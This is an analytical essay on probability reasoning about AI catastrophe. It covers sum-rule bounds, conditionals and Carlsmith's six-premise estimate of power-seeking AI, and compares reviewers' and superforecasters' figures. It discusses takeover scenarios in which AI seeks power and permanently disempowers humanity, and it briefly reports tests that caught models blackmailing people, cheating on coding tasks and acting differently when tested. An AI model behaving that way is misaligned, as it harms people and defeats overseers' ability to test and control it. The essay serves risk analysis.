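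Invalid arguments give no such guarantee. Suppose it is 90% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80% likely that John will get a higher mark than Sue. Then it must be at least 70% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But if Mary has a 90% chance of beating John at tennis, and John has an 80% chance of beating Sue, Mary's chance of beating Sue could be anything, because Sue's style of play might trouble her. *Suppes' Theorem For Probability Logic* (Doty, 2023) gives a computer-checked proof that, in basic propositional logic, an argument obeys the sum rule under every assignment of probabilities if and only if it is valid.

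If a valid argument has five premises, each with probability 0.9, the uncertainties add up to 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the sum rule guarantees only that the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.5. To see how it could be that low, suppose there are ten equally likely futures. The first premise fails only in future 1, the second only in future 2, and so on up to the fifth. Each premise is true in nine of the ten futures, but all five are true only in futures 6 to 10. If all five premises instead failed only in the same future, they would all be true in the other nine, with probability 0.9.

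Many people would multiply and get 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, which is correct if each 0.9 is the probability of a premise given that the earlier ones are true. In the ten futures just described, the first four premises are all true only in futures 5 to 10. The fifth holds in five of those six, so its conditional probability is about 0.83 rather than 0.9. Someone who judged each premise separately and then multiplied would get a number that the judgments don't support.

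Adding uncertain premises weakens the guarantee that a valid argument gives its conclusion. Ten premises, each with a probability of 0.9, guarantee nothing about how probable the conclusion is, because their uncertainties add up to 1. In *Degradation in Probability Logic*, Wallmann and Kleiter discuss a related result, that in several common forms of argument, adding premises widens the range of probabilities the conclusion could have.

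The worst case is possible only when the argument depends on every premise. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, give the example of a telephone survey of 1,000 people, 629 of whom say they are Democrats. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on every answer, so drawing it would be rash. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats would still hold if 29 of the people who said they were Democrats had answered falsely. Dung's argument is like the claim about exactly 629, because its conclusion doesn't follow if any premise is removed. If the belief in AI ruin rests on many overlapping lines of evidence, as Bensinger says, it may be more like the claim about 600. But a defender would have to show that some lines of evidence would be enough if others failed.

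### Two probabilities for "if A, then B"

Four of Dung's five premises have the form "if A, then B", and there are two ways to give such a sentence a probability. Logic textbooks usually treat it as a *material conditional*, which is false only if A is true and B is false. In ordinary life, people usually suppose that A is true and then judge how likely B is, which gives the conditional probability P(B|A).

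The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives an example in which the probability of a material conditional is much higher than the corresponding conditional probability. Someone is 90% certain that Sue won't get a job offer, and thinks there is only a 10% chance that she would decline one. That 10% is the conditional probability that she declines, given an offer. But the material conditional "if Sue gets an offer, she will decline it" has a probability of 91%, because it is true whenever there is no offer. In general, the material conditional "if A, then B" is more probable than B given A, unless A is certain or there is no chance of A without B, in which case the two probabilities are equal.

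The same gap affects the sentence "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". Suppose Carla thinks there is a 0.05 chance that anyone builds superintelligence, and only a 0.1 chance that everyone dies if someone does. Read as a material conditional, the sentence has a probability of 1 − 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.955 for her, and "if anyone builds it, not everyone dies" has a probability of 0.995. Both are nearly certain because she doubts that anyone will build it. Most people who ask Carla whether she agrees with the sentence want to know how likely she thinks it is that everyone dies if someone builds it, which is 0.1.

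Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises can mislead. Suppose the argument is "A; if A, then B; therefore B", with P(A) = 0.5 and P(B|A) = 0.5.

| Possibility | Probability | A | "Not A, or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.25 | true | true |
| A without B | 0.25 | true | false |
| No A | 0.50 | false | true |

The material conditional is true in the first and last rows, so its probability is 0.75. Multiplying the probabilities of the two premises gives 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. But both premises are true only in the first row, which has probability 0.25. Multiplying gives too high a number because most of the conditional's 0.75 comes from cases in which A, the other premise, is false.

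Multiplying P(A) by the conditional probability, 0.5 × 0.5, correctly gives 0.25. So does keeping the 0.75 and using the sum rule, 1 − (0.5 + 0.25). Adams and Levine restricted their results to plain factual claims because, when conditional probabilities measure the "if" premises, the limit on the conclusion can be a product instead.

The error grows when an argument chains several "if" premises together. Suppose an argument has one factual premise followed by four "if" premises, each starting where the last one ended. Dev gives the first premise a probability of 0.1 and each later step a probability of 0.5 if the steps before it have come true. The probability that all five premises are true is then 0.1 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.006. But as material conditionals, the four later premises have probabilities of 0.95, 0.975, 0.988 and 0.994, because Dev doubts that the first premise is true. Multiplying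 all five numbers gives about 0.09, nearly fifteen times the correct figure. Dev can avoid this error by asking how likely the second half of each "if" premise is if the first half is true.

### A lower bound is not an estimate

The philosopher William Lane Craig, who defends deductive arguments for the existence of God, long held that a valid argument is good if each premise is more probable than not. A reader asked him about an argument with three independent premises, each with a probability of 0.75, so that the probability of all three being true is about 0.42. In *Deductive Arguments and Probability*, Craig answered that 0.42 is the lowest probability the conclusion can have, and that the actual probability could be much higher. But he gave up his old standard. Premises that are each more likely than not can be unlikely to all be true, and then the argument does not guarantee that its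 conclusion is more likely than not.

To turn the lower bound into an estimate, a reader has to judge how likely the conclusion is if at least one premise is false, which the argument does not establish. Suppose the five premises of an argument for AI catastrophe have a 0.59 probability of all being true, so the argument gives a lower bound of 0.59. If the reader thinks catastrophe has a 0.2 chance when the premises are not all true, the estimate is 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.2, or about 0.67.

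Skeptics sometimes mistake a small lower bound on the probability of catastrophe for good news. Someone who gives each of the five premises a conditional probability of 0.5 gets about a 0.03 probability that all five are true, and may conclude that humanity has a 97% chance of being fine. That follows only if catastrophe is impossible whenever a premise is false. If catastrophe might also happen in other ways, such as people deliberately using AI to seize permanent power, and has a 0.1 chance when at least one premise is false, the total probability of catastrophe is about 0.13.

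Refuting a premise has a limited effect for the same reason. If a critic proves that one of the five premises is false, the lower bound from that argument falls to zero. The reader who started at 0.67 should move to the probability of catastrophe given that the premise is false. The drop may be large, depending on the premise. If nobody will build powerful AI, most other ways for AI to cause a catastrophe disappear too, but if all such AI will do what its designers want, the danger from malicious designers remains.

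Several weak arguments can also support a conclusion better than any one of them does, as Craig says of his own arguments. Suppose two valid arguments for the same conclusion each have a 0.4 chance that all their premises are true. If the two sets of premises are independent, the chance that at least one set is entirely true is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, so the conclusion is at least that probable. But if both arguments depend on the same doubtful premise, this lower bound may be no higher than 0.4. Two arguments for AI catastrophe that both assume alignment is very difficult therefore provide less combined support than they seem to.

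The same arithmetic applies to arguments that AI is safe. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined one designed to show that an AI model would not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. A small part of it was an argument, with seven components, that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. They found that 95% confidence in this part's conclusion would require 99.3% confidence in each component, whether one added up the doubts or multiplied the probabilities.

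They also tried the calculation with illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three claims that rested directly on evidence. The doubts about these claims add up to 0.7. Adding the doubts about the supporting reasoning brought the total above 1, so the minimum confidence that the argument guaranteed was zero, although the developer might still act within a week.

Barrett and colleagues' method assumes that the claims are necessary for the conclusion as well as sufficient, so multiplying independent probabilities gives the conclusion's actual probability. Without that assumption, the product is only a lower bound, since a developer might catch an attack in time even if one of the planned safeguards failed. A regulator who reads a weak safety case as proof of danger is mistaking a lower bound for the actual probability, as is a skeptic who reads a weak argument for catastrophe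 as proof of safety.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

The probabilities so far have reflected doubts about particular premises, but an argument can also contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows that the chance of such a mistake can matter more than the probability the argument produces.

They use the *law of total probability*, which splits the probability of an event across the cases in which it could happen. Let X be a catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument about its probability has no serious flaw. Then

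P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a scientific report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That number is P(X|A), the probability if the report's reasoning is right. Suppose also that a reader sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these gives one in a million for the second half of the formula, a thousand times the report's figure. The reader's total estimate should therefore be just over one in a million.

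A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model implying that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

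Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the Earth. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The safety argument relied partly on the fact that the Earth had survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people could only observe a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected argument still supported the original conclusion and put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

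Physicists have offered much smaller numbers. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. At that scale the first half of the formula hardly matters, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the physicists are wrong.

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that extra uncertainty can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. But if an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate. By the same reasoning, doubt lowers an estimate that is close to 1. Ord and colleagues also apply their method to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take the one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10% chance that they are right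 brings the estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

Suppose a developer calculates that releasing a new AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. An outside reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the calculation is seriously flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The reviewer should put the risk at about one in 10,000, a hundred times the developer's figure. Making the calculation more precise would barely help. A second, independent argument for safety would help much more, because the case for safety would fail only if both arguments did. Ord and colleagues praise a later study of black holes that the Large Hadron Collider might produce for combining two arguments in this way. The first was that such black holes would decay at once. The second was that, if they didn't, the survival of dense stars showed they would be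 harmless.

An alarming argument might put the chance of catastrophe at 0.995. If a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 0.3 chance of catastrophe if it is, the estimate falls to 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 0.93. Catastrophe is still very likely, but the chance of avoiding it has risen from 0.5% to about 7%. If the reader thinks the argument is as likely to be flawed as not, the estimate falls to about 0.65. For an argument that puts the chance at 0.1, the same 10% doubt and 0.3 fallback would change the estimate only to 0.12. Small doubts about an argument matter most when the probability it gives is close to 0 or 1.

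Readers of a deductive argument can easily count the same doubt twice. In the five-premise example, the 0.59 already accounts for the chance that a premise is false, but not for the chance that the argument only looks valid, perhaps because a key word changes its meaning, as Müller and Cannon alleged about "intelligence". If a reader puts that chance at 0.2, independent of whether the premises are true, the lower bound falls to 0.8 × 0.59, or about 0.47. A reader who lowers it again for general doubts about alignment, after already counting them in the premise about alignment, will get a number that is too low.

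## Carlsmith's six-step estimate and the numbers others put in it

Dung invited readers to assign probabilities to the premises of a finished argument. Three years earlier, Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had built an argument around such probabilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives a credence for each. Each credence after the first is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so the product of all six is the probability that every premise is true.

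Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world that is reasonably accurate about what the system would gain from having power over people.

| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Running product |
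|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
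| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first credence comes from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress. The report does not argue for it, and he encourages readers to substitute their own. He gives the second premise 80% because he expects many valuable tasks to need planning and an understanding of the wider world. Most of the other 20% covers futures in which collections of specialized programs do those tasks just as well.

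The third premise is that building AI that doesn't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building AI that does but is still attractive to deploy. Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build an AI that would never seek power. But developers only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it will meet, and they have some control over those. He thinks that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that testing would reveal many problems unless a system was hiding them. However, competition could push developers to release systems they do not fully trust, and some developers are less careful than others. He gives the premise a probability of 40%.

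The fourth premise sets the damage at a trillion dollars, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith gives it 65% because, if the third premise is true, someone is probably building dangerous systems that are tempting to use. The other 35% covers the chance that smaller accidents prompt an adequate response, that the systems' abilities are too limited, or that companies and governments avoid such an expensive mistake. He gives the fifth premise only 40% because losing control of the world is a much more extreme outcome than a trillion dollars of damage. He admits he has not thought much about the sixth.

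Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 5.1%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that do not fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new probabilities for the premises, so readers cannot tell from the report what changed his mind.

### His cautions, and the same argument in other forms

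Carlsmith warns that multiplying through many premises can bias the answer. People may fail to fully imagine a world where the earlier premises are true, and so treat the premises as less connected than they are. Also, if someone is reluctant to go above 95% for any premise, adding ten that are practically certain will cut the total by 40%. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. But Carlsmith adds that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to happen, and that some outcomes really do need many conditions.

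He also says his total is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070, since someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or release a dangerous system by accident. The total also leaves out catastrophes in which people deliberately misuse an AI that obeys them. Still, he would be much less worried about the next half-century if one of his premises turned out to be false.

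Carlsmith also has two doubts about the picture as a whole. It feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that predictions of this kind are usually wrong. The people he discusses the subject with most are also mainly those who already worry about it. He tried to allow for both doubts in his credences, so lowering his 5% again for the same reasons would count them twice.

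An appendix restates the argument in three premises to see whether the form changes the answer: APS systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (35%), and dangerous ones in use disempower people on a catastrophic scale (20%). The second figure is below the main argument's 40% because the premise is no longer conditional on strong incentives, without which fewer dangerous systems would look attractive.

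The product is 4.6%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. Whenever all six original premises are true, the three in the shorter version are true too, so the shorter version should come out at least as probable. Instead, it comes out half a percentage point lower. The discrepancy is small, and Carlsmith calls his numbers rough, but it shows that even someone trying to be consistent can get slightly different answers from two forms of one argument.

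The appendix also turns both versions around, so that each step gives the chance that things go well. For the six-premise version these chances are 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%, each applying only if none of the earlier steps has already averted the catastrophe. The total chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe is about 95%. Working through the steps shows where that 95% comes from:

- 35 points from APS systems not being feasible
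- 13 points from weak incentives
- 31 points from safe systems not being much harder to build
- 7 points from avoiding a trillion dollars of damage
- 8 points from stopping the power-seeking before it disempowers humanity
- 0.3 points from disempowerment not being a catastrophe

About half of Carlsmith's optimism in 2021 came from the chance that, by 2070, people would be unable to build such systems or would have little reason to.

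### What the reviewers entered

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own estimates. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains reviews by ten named people, several of them philosophers or AI safety researchers, and two anonymous reviewers. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a factor of over three million.

The highest estimate was from Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he used the three-premise version and entered 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought this was probably too low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy and partly because catastrophe could come in ways the premises do not cover. Most of the remaining 23% came from the chance that APS systems would take longer to arrive than he expected.

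Soares's first number is only 1.3 times Carlsmith's. His second is 2.7 times as high and his third 4.8 times, so most of the gap between 5% and 77% comes from what happens after APS systems become feasible. One reason is that Soares expects AI abilities to improve in jumps. In one of his examples, an AI that gets 90% of the way to designing microscopic machines that could kill everyone does not have 90% of the power of one that finishes. Carlsmith answered that many technologies start out poor and improve gradually, as airplanes did. He found another example more convincing, in which Soares said he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours by six-year-olds. If abilities do jump, there may be no small disasters to learn from. Soares also warned that he was using a broader idea of dangerous AI than Carlsmith's, so part of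 the disagreement may be about definitions.

Some people who entered their own numbers got estimates close to Carlsmith's. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the *Alignment Newsletter* that he got 3% without looking at Carlsmith's credences, and would have got about 4% after correcting his answer to the fourth premise.

Later, with money from Open Philanthropy, the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to 21 *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Ten of them counted as AI experts. The forecasters answered alone in September 2022, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in, and gave final answers in May 2023. The table shows their final median answers as percentages, along with those of Carlsmith and the ten reviewers who gave numbers for at least five of the six premises.

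| Forecaster | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Safe AI much harder | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
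| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | no answer | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

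Thorstad's total is so low mainly because he gave 0.1% for the third premise and 0.5% for the fifth. The others disagree most about the fifth premise, where their highest answer is 19 times the lowest. Their highest answer is about nine times the lowest for the first and fourth premises, and about five times for the third. They largely agree about incentives, where the highest answer is less than twice the lowest.

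The fifth premise concerns whether people could regain control after AI had done enormous damage. Aschenbrenner thought this would be fairly easy unless AI abilities improved suddenly or many systems secretly cooperated, because people would have security measures, control over computing power and help from other AI systems. Kokotajlo thought that once failures were that serious, disempowerment would very likely follow.

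Moderate disagreements at each step can add up to a large one. Lifland's total is about 74 times Garfinkel's, although the two differ by at most a factor of five on any premise. Lifland's answers are, in order, 2.2, 1.1, 5, 1.8, 2.7 and 1.3 times Garfinkel's, and those ratios multiply to about 74.

The overall column is not always the product of the other answers. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The higher total is not necessarily a mistake, because the product is only a lower bound and he worried about the multiple-stage fallacy.

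Wallace and the anonymous engineer both ended at 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons, so someone who saw only the totals would wrongly think they agreed. Wallace doubted that anyone could build APS systems by 2070, but thought the systems would be very dangerous if they did serious damage. The engineer was confident that people could build them, but expected people to prevent the serious damage.

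### The superforecasters' answers

*Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares superforecasters' answers with Carlsmith's own. The superforecasters were more pessimistic about the first three premises. Multiplying their median probabilities for those premises gives a 42% chance that the world reaches a point where APS systems are feasible, in demand and much harder to make safe, twice Carlsmith's 21%. But they gave catastrophe only a 0.5% chance if the world reaches that point, while he gave it 25%.

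Part of that gap depends on what the sixth premise means. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilization could realistically have, so someone who expects AI to create a good future after taking control can reject the premise. If the term includes any permanent loss of human control, as it usually does in this debate, the sixth premise adds nothing and the comparison should stop at the fifth. Carlsmith's estimate is then 5.4%, and the superforecasters' medians imply 0.5%. Carlsmith thinks the sixth premise is largely a question of ethics, and he is less inclined to defer to forecasters about it.

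Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives 0.2%, but their overall answer was 1%. One reason may be that the median of several people's products can differ from the product of their medians. Suppose three people assess two premises. One answers 0.9 and 0.3, another 0.3 and 0.9, and the last 0.3 and 0.3. The median for each premise is 0.3, so the product of the medians is 0.09. But the three people's own products are 0.27, 0.27 and 0.09, with a median of 0.27.

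That cannot explain everything, because some individuals' answers to the separate steps did not multiply to their own overall estimates. One superforecaster's answers multiply to about 0.007%, but their overall estimate was 5%, about 700 times higher. That person may have had other routes to catastrophe in mind or understood the overall question differently. Between the first round and the last, the product of the group's medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, while the median overall estimate rose from 0.3% to 1%. These changes suggest opposite conclusions about whether the discussion made superforecasters more worried. The group had also gained members between those rounds, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

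The estimates also depend on the period they cover. Over a longer period, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance that, if AGI existed by 2070, loss of control over it would cause extinction or drastically reduce humanity's potential by 2200. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, which implies at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe by 2200.

Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat in response to the superforecasters' lower numbers. He had not found their written arguments very persuasive, their record on questions about the distant future is less proven, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. But he accepted that their lower numbers should make him less confident if higher ones would have made him more so.

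### The estimate in 2026

Carlsmith's first two premises look much less doubtful than they did in 2021. AI companies now spend billions of dollars trying to build capable agents. In an online discussion of the report, one participant thought that buyers would pay more than $50 billion for a strong APS system today, but gave the second premise only a 90% to 95% probability because some other design might be more competitive by the time people can build APS systems. The first premise requires only that APS systems become feasible by 2070, so it doesn't depend on whether today's systems already fit Carlsmith's definition, which readers can dispute.

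As an illustration, suppose that both premises are now certain and that none of Carlsmith's other credences has changed:

1 × 1 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.099, or about 10%.

This nearly doubles the original figure, which is the largest increase possible from these two premises, because together they had reduced the total only by about half. To reach an estimate of 30% or 50%, a person has to be more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the later premises.

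Treating the first two premises as certain also separates Wallace's estimate from the engineer's. Wallace's answers then imply a 21% chance of permanent disempowerment, and the engineer's imply a 5% chance of existential catastrophe. The superforecasters' medians imply only 0.3%, because their optimism came almost entirely from the last three premises.

Keeping the other credences fixed is questionable, though. In 2021 Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise covered every possible arrival date for APS systems before 2070, and he noted that 50 years was a long time to make progress on safety. If the systems arrive early, researchers will have less time. Suppose his 40% was an average of 50% for early arrival and 30% for late arrival. Learning that APS systems will arrive early would then raise the third credence to 50% and the total to about 12%. Soares similarly said he would give much better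 odds if AGI came after 2070.

Experience with real systems could raise or lower the probability of the third premise. Tests have caught AI models blackmailing people and cheating on coding tasks, as came up in the dispute over Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Catching such behavior before release supports Carlsmith's hope that testing reveals problems, but if developers release the same systems without fixing them, that supports his worry that dangerous systems can still look attractive. Evidence that systems behave differently when they know they are being tested would matter more than either, because much of his optimism depends on tests being informative.

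Evidence about the fourth premise is weaker. No AI system has caused anything close to a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. But the premise is about more capable systems in a world where safe ones are much harder to build, so today's record is little direct evidence for or against it. How developers and governments respond to smaller incidents is more relevant, because Carlsmith's 35% chance of avoiding the damage depends partly on people learning from them. Evidence about the fifth premise is indirect, because nobody has ever had to regain control from AI on that scale. It includes how quickly AI abilities improve and whether defenders have AI as good as the systems they face. The sixth premise depends largely on whether a future run by AI would be a good one, which no experiment can settle.

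### Ranges instead of single numbers

Carlsmith did not claim to know his credences precisely. When he entered low and high estimates for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. Relatively small changes to each premise can produce such a range. Six credences of 0.46 multiply to about 1%, six of 0.61 to about 5%, and six of 0.86 to about 40%.

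In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 essay published under the pseudonym Froolow, Bates argued that taking such uncertainty seriously makes low risk more likely than people think. The essay used a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps but assumed that someone had invented AGI, set no deadline, and added a step to exclude deliberate misuse. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI.

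Bates then ran a simulation 5,000 times. In each run, a computer picked one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplied these answers together. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The headline figure, a kind of average called the geometric mean of the odds, was 1.6%.

One very low answer keeps the product low, however high the other answers are. If the first four draws are 60% and the fifth is 10%, the running product is about 1.3%, and even a draw of 100% for the last question can't raise it. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

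The arithmetic of low draws is correct, but critics pointed out that it does not justify lowering one's overall probability. Suppose an outcome needs two things to happen, and each has either a 0.1 or a 0.9 chance, with equal probability. If the two chances are independent, there are four equally likely cases:

| First chance | Second chance | Both happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
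| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

In three of the four cases the outcome is unlikely, but the ordinary average of the last column is 0.25, the same as multiplying two point estimates of 0.5. In general, replacing each credence with a range that has the same average leaves the overall probability unchanged if the ranges are independent. The geometric mean of the odds for these four cases is only about 0.13, and someone who bet at that figure would lose money over time.

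This explains most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%. The ordinary average of the simulated results was 9.65%. Multiplying the ordinary average answers to each question gives almost the same number, 9.7%, without a simulation. The original 18.7% was higher because it also used geometric means of odds to average the answers to each question, and in this survey those were higher than ordinary averages. Once someone has a set of possible risks and a probability for each, the chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average of those risks, weighted by their probabilities. Some statisticians and forecasters do recommend the essay's method, the geometric mean of odds, for combining several people's opinions about a single question.

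Another problem is that picking each answer from a random respondent treats the answers as unrelated. People who expect alignment to be hard may also expect it to be hard to stop an AI that has gone wrong, and both answers may depend on the same facts about how AI works. In the two-step example, suppose the chances are equally likely to be both 0.1 or both 0.9. The overall probability is then (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.41, well above the 0.25 for unrelated answers. Uncertainty about a shared cause can therefore raise the estimate, the opposite of what the essay's headline suggests.

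The 1.6% was also sensitive to a few extreme answers. After a commenter suggested trimming them, the essay's author removed the lowest tenth, and the figure rose to roughly 7%. A more fundamental problem is that the spread of survey answers measures disagreement between people, not the spread of risks across possible worlds. One person may answer 50% because they think the outcome is effectively a coin toss, while another may answer 50% because they think alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 1% risk, or nearly hopeless, with a 99% risk.

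Ranges are still useful for deciding what to investigate. In the discussion of the essay, its author gave the example of a neighborhood where some houses have faulty wiring. If a homeowner's overall chance of a fire is 10% a year, that may be an average of a 50% risk for houses wired by one electrician and a 1% risk for the others. The 10% is a fair basis for a bet, but the owner should find out who did the wiring before buying expensive insurance or selling at a loss.

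## How multiplying stages distorts the answer

Nobody can check Carlsmith's estimate until 2070, but another six-stage estimate could be checked within a year. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, lists the stages Silver thought Trump had to pass: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage, and 0.5⁶ is about 0.016, or roughly 2%.

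Trump won the nomination, but events with a 2% chance happen about one time in fifty, so his win alone does not refute the estimate. Better evidence against it comes from late March 2016, when Trump had passed the first four stages. By Silver's numbers, his chance of passing the two remaining stages was 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put his chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

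In a review of his own mistakes, quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver later said that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. Morris (2016) reported in *Fortune* that even in early January 2016, Silver had put the chance at only 12 or 13%. Not all of the error came from multiplying stages. Silver said he had never built a real statistical model, and Wang (2016) agreed in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, adding that the data had long pointed toward Trump.

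### Yudkowsky's diagnosis

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used Silver's forecast to illustrate a general error, in which someone lists several stages that must all happen, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. Yudkowsky thought this method could make almost any claim look unlikely, including true ones. He named three causes: people update too little after supposing that each stage has happened, they neglect other routes to the outcome, and they tend to assign middling probabilities.

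Yudkowsky's main concern was that forecasters don't update enough from one stage to the next. A world in which all the earlier stages have happened may be very different from the one the forecaster expects. He suspected that Silver had pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, rather than a Trump who had already won early primaries. He also thought that even people who know to assume the earlier stages have happened still update too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one.

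A jar of jelly beans shows how large this error can get. The beans are all red, all green or all blue, with equal probability. Each bean, considered separately, has a one-in-three chance of being blue, so multiplying the chances for 100 beans gives a probability of about one in 5 × 10⁴⁷ that all 100 are blue. The correct probability is one in three, because if the first bean is blue, the other 99 must be too.

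Elections are less extreme, but a candidate's results also have a common cause. Suppose a forecaster in 2015 thought there was a 10% chance that Trump was a strong candidate and a 90% chance that he was a weak one. A strong candidate has a 95% chance of passing each stage, and a weak one has a 45% chance. Trump's chance of passing the first stage is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.5, the same as Silver's estimate. But each success makes it more likely that he is strong, so his chances at the later stages rise to 0.55, 0.62, 0.71, 0.79 and 0.86. The six probabilities multiply to about 0.08, five times Silver's result. Once Trump had passed four stages, this forecaster would give him a 68% chance of the nomination, close to the markets' 75%.

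People who disagree about AI should update in the same way. Suppose Lena doubts that three early steps toward catastrophe will happen, and her colleague Omar expects all of them. If all three happen, Omar will have been right three times, and Lena should give more weight to his view of the fourth step, even if she still can't see why he holds it.

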